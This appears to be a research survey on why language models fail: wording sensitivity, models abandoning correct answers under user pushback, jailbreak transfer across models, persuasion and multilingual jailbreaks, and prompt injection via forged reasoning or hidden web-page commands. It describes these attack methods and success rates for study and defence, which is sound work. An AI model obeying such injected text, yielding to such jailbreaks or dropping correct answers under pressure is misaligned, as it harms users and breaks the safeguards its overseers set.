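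A model's tendency to give in to disputes has to be described even more narrowly. Model rankings agreed at only 0.61 between two wordings of a mild dispute, and rankings under disputes agreed at 0.30 to 0.63 between answer formats. Predicting which models will back down after an objection therefore requires knowing roughly what the user will say and what format the model must answer in.

This is closer to the adversarial-ML prediction that scores on different tests would agree little unless the inputs were alike. But deciding which inputs are alike takes some psychology. The models ranked much the same under insults as under polite disputes, with an agreement of 0.75, though "You are so stupid" and "I don't think your answer is right" have almost no words in common. In both cases, the user rejects the answer without offering another. In these experiments, thinking about what people do in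 conversation helped sort the tests into groups, but a general trait of gullibility did not predict how a model would do from one group to the next.

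## How much do harmless changes of wording explain?

In most of the experiments so far, someone put pressure on the model, such as a user who objected or a patient who kept insisting. Adversarial machine learning also predicts errors without pressure. A typo or a reworded sentence should change some answers, even though a person would ignore it. Human psychology predicts small effects, because the question still means the same thing.

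### Fifteen ways to alter a question

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, took six published multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning and altered the questions in 15 ways. The researchers, most of them at Meta, sorted the alterations into four groups:

- Word-level changes include typos, extra spaces, split or merged words, and the deletion of common words such as "of".
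- Padding puts quotation marks, spaces or blank lines before and after the prompt.
- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrase rewrites the question with synonyms, with a different sentence structure, or freely.

The comparison works only if the altered questions keep the same answers. Three experts and a GPT-5 judge checked samples of the four riskiest word-level changes for lost or altered information. The judge flagged five failures in 2,400 cases, and its verdicts matched the experts' 94 per cent of the time. In the failures, the edit had damaged wording that expressed logic or quantity, for instance by splitting "greater than".

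The definition of an adversarial example also requires that a competent person would still give the same answer, but nobody gave the altered tests to people. In the standard setting, every word had a 50 per cent chance of a typo, so people might have lost a few points too.

Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open models. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy three of them lost, averaged over the six tests.

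| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 78.6% | 74.0% | 78.5% |
| Typos | 4.3 | 9.3 | 8.5 |
| Runs of extra spaces | 6.5 | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| Quotation marks around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 16.5 |
| Added persona | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| Added emotional phrase | 0.6 | 4.1 | 0.0 |
| Paraphrase with synonyms | 0.1 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| Paraphrase with new sentence structure | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.6 |

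Typos lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-8B several times as much as a persona, an emotional phrase or a paraphrase did. Human psychology predicted the effect of paraphrase well, since these two models mostly gave the same answer when a question was reworded. It doesn't explain why quotation marks lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 16.5 points.

GPT-5's score fell by about four points or more under every change except padding. Even extra spaces around punctuation lowered it by 3.7 points, so the drop with a persona may have little to do with the persona itself.

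Adding a persona cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 43.5 to 28.7 per cent, but this may not mean that personas in particular sway the model, because putting quotation marks around the prompt cut its accuracy to 21.9 per cent. When the prompt contained worked examples as well, accuracy fell to 10.7 per cent. Random guessing would do better than that on questions with four or five options, so many of the model's replies probably contained no answer that the scoring program could find.

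The study has other limits. The tests score only the option letter, so they don't measure any damage to the explanation. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since. The averages also depend on the choice of tests. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six tests, the 95 per cent interval for GPT-5's worst loss under paraphrase ran from 0.7 to 12.4 points.

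### Hard questions and awkward wordings

An average loss understates how often answers change, because a new wording can fix one answer while it spoils another. Romanou and colleagues therefore also split the variance of the results into a part that comes from the difficulty of the questions and a part that comes from their wording. Let pᵢ be the share of wordings of question i that the model answers correctly. Then

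total variance = variance of pᵢ across questions + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The last term is zero for a question the model always gets right or always gets wrong, and largest for one it gets right in half of the wordings. Brittleness is this term divided by the total variance.

Suppose a model answers four questions, each in four wordings, and gets 4, 4, 2 and 0 of the wordings right. It is correct 10 times out of 16, or 62.5 per cent of the time, so the total variance is 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.234. The wording affects the result only on the third question, where the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The other three questions have no variance across wordings, so the average over all four is 0.25/4 = 0.0625. Brittleness therefore accounts for 0.0625/0.234, or 27 per cent, of the total variance, and difficulty accounts for the other 73 per cent.

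By this measure, wording accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. These shares are upper bounds because the researchers ran each wording only once, so they include any variation that would have appeared if the same wording had been run again.

A model can be highly brittle even if changes of wording barely affect its accuracy. For example, if a model always gets 98 of 100 questions right and gets the other two right in half of the wordings, its accuracy is 99 per cent, and a change of wording can lower its score by at most two points. Its brittleness is still 51 per cent because there is hardly any other variance. Something like this may have happened on MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, where wording accounted for more than half of the variance. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models are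 now about equally good at the material, which leaves wording as the main source of differences.

### Why typos do more harm than filler words

"Harmless change" is too broad a category to predict much. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of change that most readers would hardly notice: replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key in a tenth of the words, swapping two adjacent letters in a tenth of the words, and adding fillers such as "um" and "you know". On mathematical word problems, the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B fell from 84.5 to 70.6 per cent with wrong keys and to 56.9 per cent with swapped letters. With fillers, it was 84.0 per cent.

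The explanation is that a typo breaks a familiar word into unusual tokens, whereas "um" adds a familiar token and leaves the others intact. Zhu and colleagues found that these unusual tokens change what the model reads and also draw attention (the mechanism that determines which tokens influence one another) away from the useful parts of the question. When they gave models the attention pattern from the clean question but left the typos in place, three of four models became less accurate. Restoring both the attention pattern and the original tokens recovered 45 to 71 per cent of the lost accuracy in three of the four.

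Some of these typos were not harmless. When a letter swap changed a number, models lost a previously correct answer 77 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent when it changed only other words. If a typo turns 14 into 41, a careful person will get the answer wrong too, so the altered question is not an adversarial example. In another experiment by Zhu and colleagues, accuracy fell by 21.0 points when they damaged the relevant part of a problem and by 2.5 points when they damaged an irrelevant sentence of equal length. Damage to the relevant part would also lower people's accuracy more, so this result does not show which framing better predicts how models fail.

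Errors typical of scanned text complicate the explanation based on fragments. They broke words up more than letter swaps did, but they lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on word problems less, from 95 per cent to between 91 and 93, compared with 79 for letter swaps. Zhu and colleagues suggest that scanning errors produce pieces already familiar to the model from training. This explanation is another case of distribution shift, and it can predict failures only if someone measures how familiar the pieces are before running the test.

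Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, compared types of change by their effect inside the model. Let h be the list of numbers that represents the prompt at some layer of the network, Δh the amount by which an edit changes it, and g the gradient, which measures how strongly the log-probability of the correct next token depends on h. For small changes, approximately,

|Δ log p| ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖Δh‖.

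An edit that barely moves h can therefore change the answer only slightly. Typos moved h most, followed by errors of spacing, capitalisation and punctuation, and then by synonyms. A large movement can change the answer a lot but doesn't have to. When Liu and Chu cancelled the movement at one layer, though, the models became less sensitive to wording. These were small models, with at most four billion weights. In Brittlebench, typos also lowered Qwen3-8B's score more than extra spaces or paraphrase did, but extra spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score more than typos did.

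### Reasoning does not repair the damage

Extra reasoning did not help GPT-5.4 work out misspelt questions in the way that rereading more slowly usually helps a person. Zhu and colleagues gave the model four tests with reasoning off and again with reasoning set to high. Its accuracy on clean questions was almost the same in both settings.

| Kind of typo | Points lost without reasoning | Points lost with high reasoning |
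|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring key | 9.3 | 14.7 |
| Swapped letters | 5.0 | 8.7 |

This is weak evidence that reasoning makes matters worse, because each test had only 100 questions. Reasoning halved the loss from wrong keys on one of the four tests, but on average there was no sign that it reduced the loss. Romanou and colleagues report that step-by-step reasoning in Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly reduced the loss from three kinds of word-level change, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

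Reasoning helped much more against objections in Pokharel and Agrawal's experiments than it did against typos, although the typo experiments used different models and tests. If the same remedy helps greatly with one failure and hardly at all with the other, the two probably have different causes, even though both could be called "sensitivity to the input".

Other remedies that would help a person also failed. Warning Llama-3.1-8B that the text contained noise lowered its accuracy further in all four combinations of test and typo. When Zhu and colleagues had the model correct the text before answering, its score on a reading test fell from 73 to 13 per cent, because it rewrote parts of the passage that the question depended on.

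### A false claim compared with other errors

Brittlebench's personas and emotional phrases do not suggest a wrong answer, so they are weak tests of social influence. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) compared a more direct social cue with other kinds of error. They gave 13 models the first steps of a solution to a school mathematics problem, corrupted in one of five ways, and asked for the rest. They used 100 problems for each kind of corruption. The social cue was a sentence saying that the problem's author believed a false equation. The table shows the points of accuracy lost compared with an intact partial solution.

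| Corruption | Average of 13 models | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result in a calculation | 18.0 | 35 | 7 |
| Change of units | 8.6 | 7 | 8 |
| False claim by the problem's author | 2.8 | 17 | 0 |
| Missing steps | 2.2 | 3 | 0 |
| Superfluous steps | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

On average, a wrong calculation did more than six times as much damage as a false claim by an authority. But the comparison was unequal, because the wrong calculation replaced the correct one, while the false claim appeared next to a correct line that contradicted it. Some of the claims were also absurd, such as that three quarters of 4,000 is −8,528. More plausible claims might have had more influence.

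One could also describe the reaction to wrong calculations as credulity. When one partial solution gave 42 + 14 as 54, GPT-4o mini continued from 54 without checking it. A person hurrying to finish a colleague's sum might do the same. Gemini 3 Flash identified a similar mistake in another problem as a typo and recalculated. Whether we call the failure credulity or error propagation, the useful prediction is that models will often build on a wrong intermediate result, small models more than large ones.

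The false claim sometimes did harm without persuading the model. Ministral 8B did not adopt the author's supposed view that 40 + 5 = 4, but after reading it, the model reinterpreted a simple problem about adding five squats a day and arrived at 60 instead of 45. Neither framing would have predicted that particular mistake. (The losses from changed units also need caution, since some questions did not say which unit the answer should have.)

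The adversarial-ML framing predicted that harmless changes of wording would affect models about as much as social pressure does. In most of the models in Brittlebench, these changes had a larger effect than mild social cues, such as a persona or an emotional phrase. But their effect was much smaller than that of direct contradiction in conversation. No change of wording in the Brittlebench table lowered a model's score by more than 17 points, whereas the small assistants in Yao and colleagues' experiments abandoned most of their correct answers when users objected and named a different answer.

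### Random rewording and deliberate search

The measured effect of paraphrasing varies between studies. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that paraphrasing school science questions lowered the scores of two seven-billion-parameter models by 6 to 10 points. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports no reliable shift in four models' choices on 262 reworded questions about whether to attend first to a living being or an object. Two other models had judged those rewordings equivalent to the originals, so the result does not cover arbitrary rewording.

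Some of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from how answers are scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) put questions from six tests into 12 templates that varied the instructions and the answer format. When they scored answers conventionally, by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, Gemma 2's accuracy on a science test ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether the replies were correct, the standard deviation was half a point.

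Although this average was very stable, individual answers still changed with the wording. When people marked Gemma 2's replies to 50 questions from the same test, 14 per cent of the questions had a right answer under some templates and a wrong one under others. Across all six tests the figure was 27 per cent. A user who asks a question in one wording would hardly notice, but someone who tries all 12 wordings and keeps the worst reply would find many more errors.

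The advantage of being able to keep trying is easy to calculate in a simple case. If each rewording of a question fails independently with probability q, the chance that at least one of k rewordings fails is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

With q = 0.02 and k = 100, the formula gives 87 per cent, although an ordinary user would see an error only 2 per cent of the time. In practice, failures cluster on questions where the model's answer has only a small lead, so they are not independent. A search would succeed more often than the formula implies on those questions and less often on the rest.

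Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025) carried out such a search in *SECA*. They started with 347 questions for which all their target models, including GPT-4o mini and several small open models, preferred the right answer. For each question, they looked for a natural rewording that made a particular wrong answer as likely as possible, and used another model to check that the meaning was unchanged. The search often found a wording that made a model fail, and almost none of the rewordings changed the meaning or read unnaturally. One example replaces "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" with a sentence about doubling the value of p.

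The adversarial-ML framing predicted that such wordings would exist, and human psychology did not. To help anticipate failures, it must also predict what these wordings look like, which it does only partly. Liang and colleagues found that longer rewordings with more varied vocabulary were more likely to succeed. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) scored replies to 132,000 prompt variants and found that quality was more stable when prompts used technical terms and explicit instructions. Prompts with high average scores also varied less, partly because scores near the top of a scale have little room to vary. A change of style can also affect which speaker a model attributes text to, which matters more for prompt injection than for test questions.

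A company that wants to know how well a model will handle its customers' typing can therefore use average losses from random edits, like those in Brittlebench, preferably measured on its own customers' messages. If it expects attackers, it needs the results of a deliberate search instead.

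## What does the transfer of jailbreaks between models show?

An attacker who searches long enough can often find an input that makes a particular model fail. If the failure is a quirk of that model, the same input should not work on a model that another company trained from scratch. But jailbreaks often transfer to other models, so something the models share must cause at least part of the failure.

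Human psychology predicts that persuasive jailbreaks will transfer between models because the models share habits learned from human text, while adversarial machine learning predicts that jailbreaks will transfer between models with similar training and internal structure, even jailbreaks that make no sense to people.

### From image classifiers to chat models

Researchers knew about transfer long before chatbots. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) credits Szegedy and colleagues with showing that an adversarial image made for one classifier can fool another. Later work found transfer even between different kinds of learning algorithm, but in one large study, images altered to produce a particular wrong label did not transfer between network designs. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) found that the boundaries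 between labels are in nearly the same places in different models, so a change that crosses a boundary in one model often crosses it in another. The paper also gives examples in which transfer does not occur.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed a reason for transfer. A classifier learns to use any pattern that helps it predict the label, whether or not people can see the pattern. Let y be +1 for a picture of a dog and −1 for a picture of a cat, and let f(x) measure how strongly some pattern is present in image x. The pattern is useful if, on average over images,

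E[y · f(x)] > 0.

It is useful but non-robust if an attacker who may make a tiny change d to each image can reverse the relationship:

E[min over d of y · f(x + d)] < 0.

A faint change to the pixels may reverse a fine texture that happens to be more common in pictures of dogs, but it cannot remove a dog's ears.

To test whether classifiers learn such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues altered images very slightly so that an existing classifier mistook each class for another, then gave the images those wrong labels. To a person, the images would just look mislabelled. Yet a new network trained only on these images correctly classified 43.7 per cent of ordinary images in a ten-class test, where guessing would get 10 per cent. Learning from what people see in the training images would have led the network to wrong answers, so it must have learned from patterns that people don't notice.

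If two networks rely on the same hidden patterns, a change that reverses those patterns should fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled images. The designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by adversarial images from the original network. This supports the explanation, although Ilyas and colleagues note that adversarial examples can have other causes. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) lists rival explanations of transfer, including model complexity.

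People may be able to pick up some of the hidden patterns that models respond to. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to an adversarial image, and they did well above chance for most of the images. However, guessing a machine's answer is not the same as being fooled by the image.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed the same kind of transfer between chat models. The researchers used an automated search to find strings of text that made small open models comply with harmful requests, then tested the strings on commercial models with 388 such requests. At least one string worked for 86.6 per cent of the requests on GPT-3.5, 66.0 per cent on Google's PaLM 2 and 46.9 per cent on GPT-4, but only 2.1 per cent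 on Claude 2. Without the strings, none of these models complied with more than 8 per cent of the requests.

The strings were mostly nonsense, so nobody reasoning from how people are persuaded would have expected them to work on one model, let alone several. Zou and colleagues suggest that the strings may have succeeded so often on OpenAI's models because Vicuna, one of the open models, was trained on ChatGPT's replies.

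Jailbreaks still transfer unevenly between models. In tests reported in *JailBound* (2026), they transferred best to several families of open models, less well to Google's Gemini models, and worst to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Jailbreaks from one Qwen model worked 36 to 50 per cent of the time on four smaller Qwen models and 24 to 50 per cent on four Llama models. A shared developer is therefore a poor guide to whether a jailbreak will transfer.

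### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two causes of jailbreaks, both of which lie in how developers train assistants.

Competing objectives arise because developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. With some prompts, the model can't refuse without breaking a harmless-looking instruction or producing an unlikely continuation. Wei and colleagues tested this by reversing the instructions thought to create this conflict in one type of jailbreak. GPT-4 then complied with none of the harmful requests in their test set.

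Mismatched generalization arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may understand a request in an unusual form even though its safety training included no examples of refusing requests in that form.

The competing-objectives explanation resembles an anthropomorphic one. The model is like an employee torn between pleasing a customer and obeying a manager, and someone who knew how such employees behave could guess which requests would be hard for a model to refuse. But Wei and colleagues attribute the conflict to what developers reward during training, so their explanation doesn't require the model to want to please anyone.

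Mismatched generalization is a form of distribution shift in which a model's safety training covers an input poorly but the rest of its training covers it well. The second condition matters because a model that can barely interpret a request cannot give much of a harmful answer, even if its safety training doesn't cover it.

Both causes predict that jailbreaks will transfer, because developers at different companies train their assistants in broadly similar stages and so may create the same conflicts and leave the same gaps. Wei and colleagues also argue that larger models will not solve either problem, because the conflict comes from the training goals and a larger model understands more kinds of input that its safety training may have missed.

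Unlike classic adversarial examples, jailbreaks bring out an ability instead of causing an error, and people can usually understand them. A meaningless string added to a harmful request still meets the definition of an adversarial example, because a competent person would refuse the request with or without the string. A believable cover story is harder to classify, since it might change the person's decision too.

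### Predicting transfer from harmless prompts

We can't tell from either cause which pairs of models will share a jailbreak. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) looked for a measure that predicts this in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They tested 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 500 million and 70 billion weights. They combined 33 types of jailbreak with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 inputs.

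Each model replied to each input ten times, and another model scored every reply from 0 to 1 for how helpful and harmful it was. The average of the ten scores is the jailbreak's strength on that model. A jailbreak counts as successful if the highest of the ten scores is at least 0.5. Using ten replies matters because a model may refuse once by chance.

To measure how similar two models are, Angell and colleagues gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts. A model represents a prompt internally as a long list of numbers, so one can find the prompts that it represents most similarly. The researchers recorded the 100 nearest neighbours of every prompt in each model and calculated

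similarity = neighbour links found in both models / neighbour links found in either model.

Suppose we look at only three neighbours of a question about boiling eggs. In one model they concern poaching eggs, cooking rice and baking bread, and in the other they concern poaching eggs, cooking rice and painting walls. Two of the four different neighbours appear in both models, so the models' similarity on this prompt is 0.5. The measure compares only which prompts each model treats as alike, not how it encodes them. Since all the prompts are harmless, safety training should have little direct influence on the measure.

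Angell and colleagues then asked how well a jailbreak's strength on one model (the source) predicts its success on another (the target). They used the AUROC, the probability that a random jailbreak that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a random one that failed. For example, if two successful jailbreaks had strengths of 0.9 and 0.4 on the source, and two failed ones had 0.6 and 0.1, the successful jailbreak would be stronger in three of the four pairings. The AUROC would then be 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

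The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No pair with high similarity had weak transfer, but some pairs with low similarity had strong transfer, perhaps because some jailbreaks work on almost any model. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion weights, but only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of those are 70-billion-weight Llama models, so this is weak evidence about how the relationship changes with size.

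A correlation could arise because similar models also had similar safety training. To test for a causal effect, Angell and colleagues took three pairs of models from different families and trained one model in each pair to imitate the other's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in the imitating model's own refusals so that it would not forget how to refuse, but used none of the other model's replies to harmful requests. In the pair with the largest gain, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42.

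In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator after training were more likely to work on the model it imitated than those that were strong before. This held for the fixed set of jailbreaks and for new ones found on the imitator. The imitated model never changed, so the training must have altered which jailbreaks counted as strong on the imitator. The imitator may have come to share the other model's weaknesses, as Angell and colleagues conclude. Or training may have made the imitator harder to jailbreak, so that only jailbreaks that work on most models still counted as strong. Training the imitator on a third model's replies would help distinguish these explanations.

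Angell and colleagues argue that jailbreaks succeed because of a deeper flaw in how models represent text, not merely because safety training fails on unfamiliar inputs. Their results show that a gap in the safety data is not enough to explain transfer, because imitating harmless replies changed which jailbreaks transferred. But the way a model represents text also affects how its safety training generalizes. If two models represent the same prompts as similar, safety training may work on the same inputs in both and fail on the same others. The flaw in representation may thus be part of why safety training fails on unfamiliar inputs, rather than an alternative explanation.

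An outsider can estimate how similar models are without access to their internals. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, compared the replies of 82 models from 24 providers. Models that replied alike tended to be about equally easy to jailbreak, and replies to harmless prompts predicted susceptibility about as well as replies to a typical category of harmful prompts. Susceptibility looks more like a general trait than anything in Huang and Zhang's tests of opinions and objections. But the finding concerns how often jailbreaks succeed on a model, so an attacker or a developer can't use it to predict which jailbreak will work.

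Similarity in behaviour also helped in choosing defences. Helm and colleagues placed an example of a refusal before each prompt and looked for the example that best protected each model. Using the example chosen for the model with the most similar replies lowered a model's jailbreak success rate by 32.7 percentage points, compared with 28.6 for the example chosen for another model from the same provider. These figures relied on a simple search for refusal phrases, and the advantage nearly disappeared when a language model judged the replies instead (22.1 against 21.2 points). The defence also reduced the share of harmless requests that models answered from 73 to 41 per cent.

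### Models with the same training but different weaknesses

Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks are not "idiosyncratic quirks" of individual models. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, show that this is only partly true. They took three base models trained on each of 25 pretraining datasets. The three came from separate training runs with different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data. The researchers then gave two copies of each base model the same safety training, with the examples in different orders, which made 150 models.

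Each model replied 20 times to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which gave a rate of failing to refuse for each prompt. After correction for sampling noise, these rates had a correlation of 0.984 between two models built on the same base model, 0.811 between models from separate runs on the same data, and 0.779 between models trained on different data. Sharing a base model therefore raised the correlation much more than sharing only training data did.

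Random seeds do not fully explain the difference. When Chang and colleagues repeated a run with the same initial weights and data order, the resulting models correlated at only 0.844, because tiny differences in how the hardware performed calculations produced different models.

Much of the 0.779 correlation between models with different data comes from differences between the prompts, because nearly every model refuses the plainest harmful requests and fails under the strongest jailbreaks. On a subset of the prompts, Chang and colleagues removed the average effect of each request and each type of jailbreak. The correlation between models that shared a base model was then 0.525 higher than between models that shared only the data, up from a difference of 0.210.

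Of 91 jailbreak templates, the same one was most effective on both models in 67 per cent of pairs that shared a base model, but in only 27 per cent of pairs that shared just the data. The data mattered more for how often a model failed overall. It accounted for about half of the variation in that rate between models, though this estimate is imprecise.

All of these models had at most a billion weights, so larger ones may behave differently. The results still make the adversarial-ML forecast more specific. Two models built on the same base model are likely to share particular weaknesses, at least when their safety training is also the same, but similar training alone is not enough. Human psychology gives no reason to expect that two models with the same data and the same refusal training would be vulnerable to different jailbreaks because of rounding differences.

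Separate models seem to share ways of treating text, rather than the exact numbers they use to represent it. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports tests on eight language models in which attacks inserted directly into one model's internal representations did not work on the others, even though text jailbreaks are known to transfer. (Researchers have also largely failed to find images that jailbreak several models.) This result is compatible with those of Angell and colleagues, because two models can treat the same prompts as similar while encoding them differently.

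### Persuasive jailbreaks

Socially persuasive prompts also transfer between models. In the Wharton experiments, the same principles of persuasion raised compliance in models from three companies. Both framings predict this, because models trained on overlapping text should have similar social habits and weaknesses. Transfer alone is therefore not evidence for one framing over the other.

The evidence is more informative when it shows which kinds of jailbreak transfer. Nonsense strings that work on several models favour the adversarial-ML framing. The anthropomorphic framing would gain support if, among jailbreaks that work equally well on the source model, the ones people find most persuasive transferred best. None of these studies collected the persuasiveness ratings needed to test this, but two compared persuasion tactics across models.

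Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PsychJail*, trained an automated persuader against each of four open models and then tested it on the other three. The persuader trained against Gemma-2-9B succeeded 84.6 per cent of the time on the other models, while the one trained against Mistral-7B succeeded 57.2 per cent of the time. The gap is partly because the Mistral persuader faced harder targets, but on the same target, Llama-3.1-8B, the success rates were still about 69 and 44 per cent. Training against a model that is hard to persuade seems to produce tactics that transfer better.

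Stories and logical arguments worked on several models, whereas tactics based on commitments or relationships mattered mainly for Mistral. Feng and colleagues use this difference to explain why the Mistral persuader transferred poorly. It can be only part of the explanation, because those tactics accounted for just 7.8 per cent of the successes against Mistral. The researchers also conjecture that each model has a psychological profile, such as "rationalist" for Llama. The persuader chose which tactics to use, so a tactic it rarely tried might have worked well.

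In *IndicSafeEval*, Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026) rewrote 300 harmful questions using each of six tactics chosen in advance, then tested five open models in several languages. Appealing to what the listener supposedly already believes was the weakest tactic on all five models, but the strongest tactic varied. Citing an authority worked best on three models, misrepresenting the request's purpose on another, and making a logical argument on the fifth. In the tests by Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues, by contrast, authority was the weakest principle for one model. A tactic's success on one model is therefore some guide to its success on another, but not a reliable one.

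### Persuasion in five languages

A simple forecast from distribution shift is that jailbreaks work best in languages with little training data, because safety training covers those languages least. Mondal and colleagues translated their persuasive prompts from English into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi. They tested the prompts on five open models, including Llama-3-Nanda-10B, which was trained mainly on Hindi and English. They tested two more models on a single category of harm. The table gives the percentage of prompts that produced a harmful reply.

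| Language | Five open models | Nanda only | Other four open models | Llama-3.3-70B (one category) | GPT-4o mini (one category) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66 | – | – | – | – |
| Hindi | 72 | 68 | 73 | 48 | 35 |
| Bengali | 66 | 26 | 76 | 54 | 53 |
| Marathi | 67 | 38 | 74 | 46 | 45 |
| Punjabi | 59 | 23 | 67 | 39 | 52 |

The simple forecast was wrong for the open models. Jailbreaks succeeded least often in Punjabi on all five, and persuasion worked far better on Nanda in Hindi than in the other three Indian languages. Mondal and colleagues suggest that low success rates may reflect weak command of a language rather than better safety. In one test, the success rate for Punjabi prompts about illegal activity rose from 69 to 82 per cent when the model replied in English. Poor translation seems an unlikely cause of the low Punjabi rates, because the Punjabi prompts scored higher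 than the Hindi ones on an automated check of how closely they matched the meaning of the English originals.

Human psychology gets the direction right, since nobody can be talked into something in a language they barely understand. The extra condition in mismatched generalization leads to the same prediction, because a jailbreak needs a language that the model knows well but its safety training covers poorly. This condition could also explain why the average was lower in English than in Hindi, since models are usually most fluent in English but also get most of their safety training in it. However, this explanation came after the results, and nobody measured fluency and safety training coverage separately.

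GPT-4o mini fits the simple forecast better. It was safest in Hindi and gave harmful replies about as often in Punjabi as in Bengali. OpenAI's safety training may cover Hindi better than the open developers' training does, though a single category of harm is weak evidence. If so, any model will be most vulnerable in a language where the effect of its safety training has weakened more than its fluency, and a developer could look for such languages before trying any jailbreak.

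## Does prompt injection work because models are credulous or because they misread who is speaking?

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page that contains a hidden command to send a private file to a stranger. If the model obeys, it may have been credulous, treating the command as a stranger's request and accepting it too readily, or it may have mistaken the command for the user's own. An office worker can make the same two mistakes, by believing a stranger's excuse or by taking a forged email for one from the boss, and learning to question excuses helps only with the first.

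### Role tags

Role tags are the markers that separate one speaker's text from another's in a model's context. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) distinguish five roles. The system role holds the developer's standing instructions, the user role holds the user's messages, and the tool role holds web pages and other outside data. The model's own text has two roles, one for its replies and one for its private reasoning.

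The tags are meant to mark how much authority each piece of text has. The developer's instructions take priority over the user's, and the model should treat text from a tool as information, never as instructions. The model's own reasoning has a special kind of authority, because reasoning would be useless if the model had to re-examine every earlier conclusion.

Ye and colleagues trace the tags to a formatting trick. Around 2020, people formatted prompts like a play script, with a label for each speaker, so that a model would answer a question instead of continuing it. ChatGPT's developers turned the labels into tags that only their software could insert. Developers later added the tool and reasoning roles as they needed them, and nobody planned the set of roles as a security system.

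An outsider normally cannot forge a tag, because the software breaks up any tag that a user types. A model that relied on the tags could therefore ignore every command in a web page, however it was worded. But the model has to learn what the tags mean from training. Earlier studies had found that moving an instruction from one role to another often left the output unchanged, but they could not show whether the models had misread the role or had read it correctly and ignored its rank.

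### Prompt injection as a confidence trick

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) comes close to explaining prompt injection as credulity. It reports that models have become less vulnerable to bare commands, and that the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering, which manipulates people into breaking security rules. One attack from 2025, an email with a believable business pretext, worked on ChatGPT half the time in testing. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds and must expect some customers to lie. Filters that screen incoming text usually miss such attacks because they would have to detect a lie, often without the necessary context.

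If models are credulous, good reasons should persuade them more than absurd ones. Rewording an argument without changing its meaning should make little difference, and warning models to be suspicious should help them resist.

OpenAI's main remedy cannot test these forecasts, because it limits the damage from successful attacks whether the model was credulous or misread who was speaking. For example, when ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, a separate check either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer. Shops cap the refunds a clerk can give for the same reason.

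### Absurd reasons and a change of style

Ye and colleagues tested the forecasts with an attack whose text resembled the model's own reasoning and gave a reason to comply. The text always arrived in the user's message or in tool output, so its tag was correct. Across 313 harmful requests to six OpenAI models from 2025, plain wording and standard jailbreaks succeeded 0 to 4 per cent of the time. Their attack succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on o4-mini and two open models, and 17 to 52 per cent on three versions of GPT-5.

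They then compared plausible justifications with obviously absurd ones, which made permission depend on an irrelevant detail about the user. The plausible ones succeeded 63 per cent of the time and the absurd ones 60 per cent, so the quality of the reason hardly mattered, contrary to the first forecast. This result alone doesn't rule out credulity, because a reader who believed everything would also accept both kinds.

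The next experiment makes that reading unlikely. Another model reworded each attack, keeping the argument but removing the vocabulary and sentence structure typical of the target's reasoning. The attacks' success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent. A model that accepts any reason should accept the same reason in different words. In their later write-up, Ye and colleagues report that replacing one two-word phrase lowered success by 19 per cent. They also found that the attack worked however extreme the request was, whereas persuasion usually meets more resistance as requests become more extreme.

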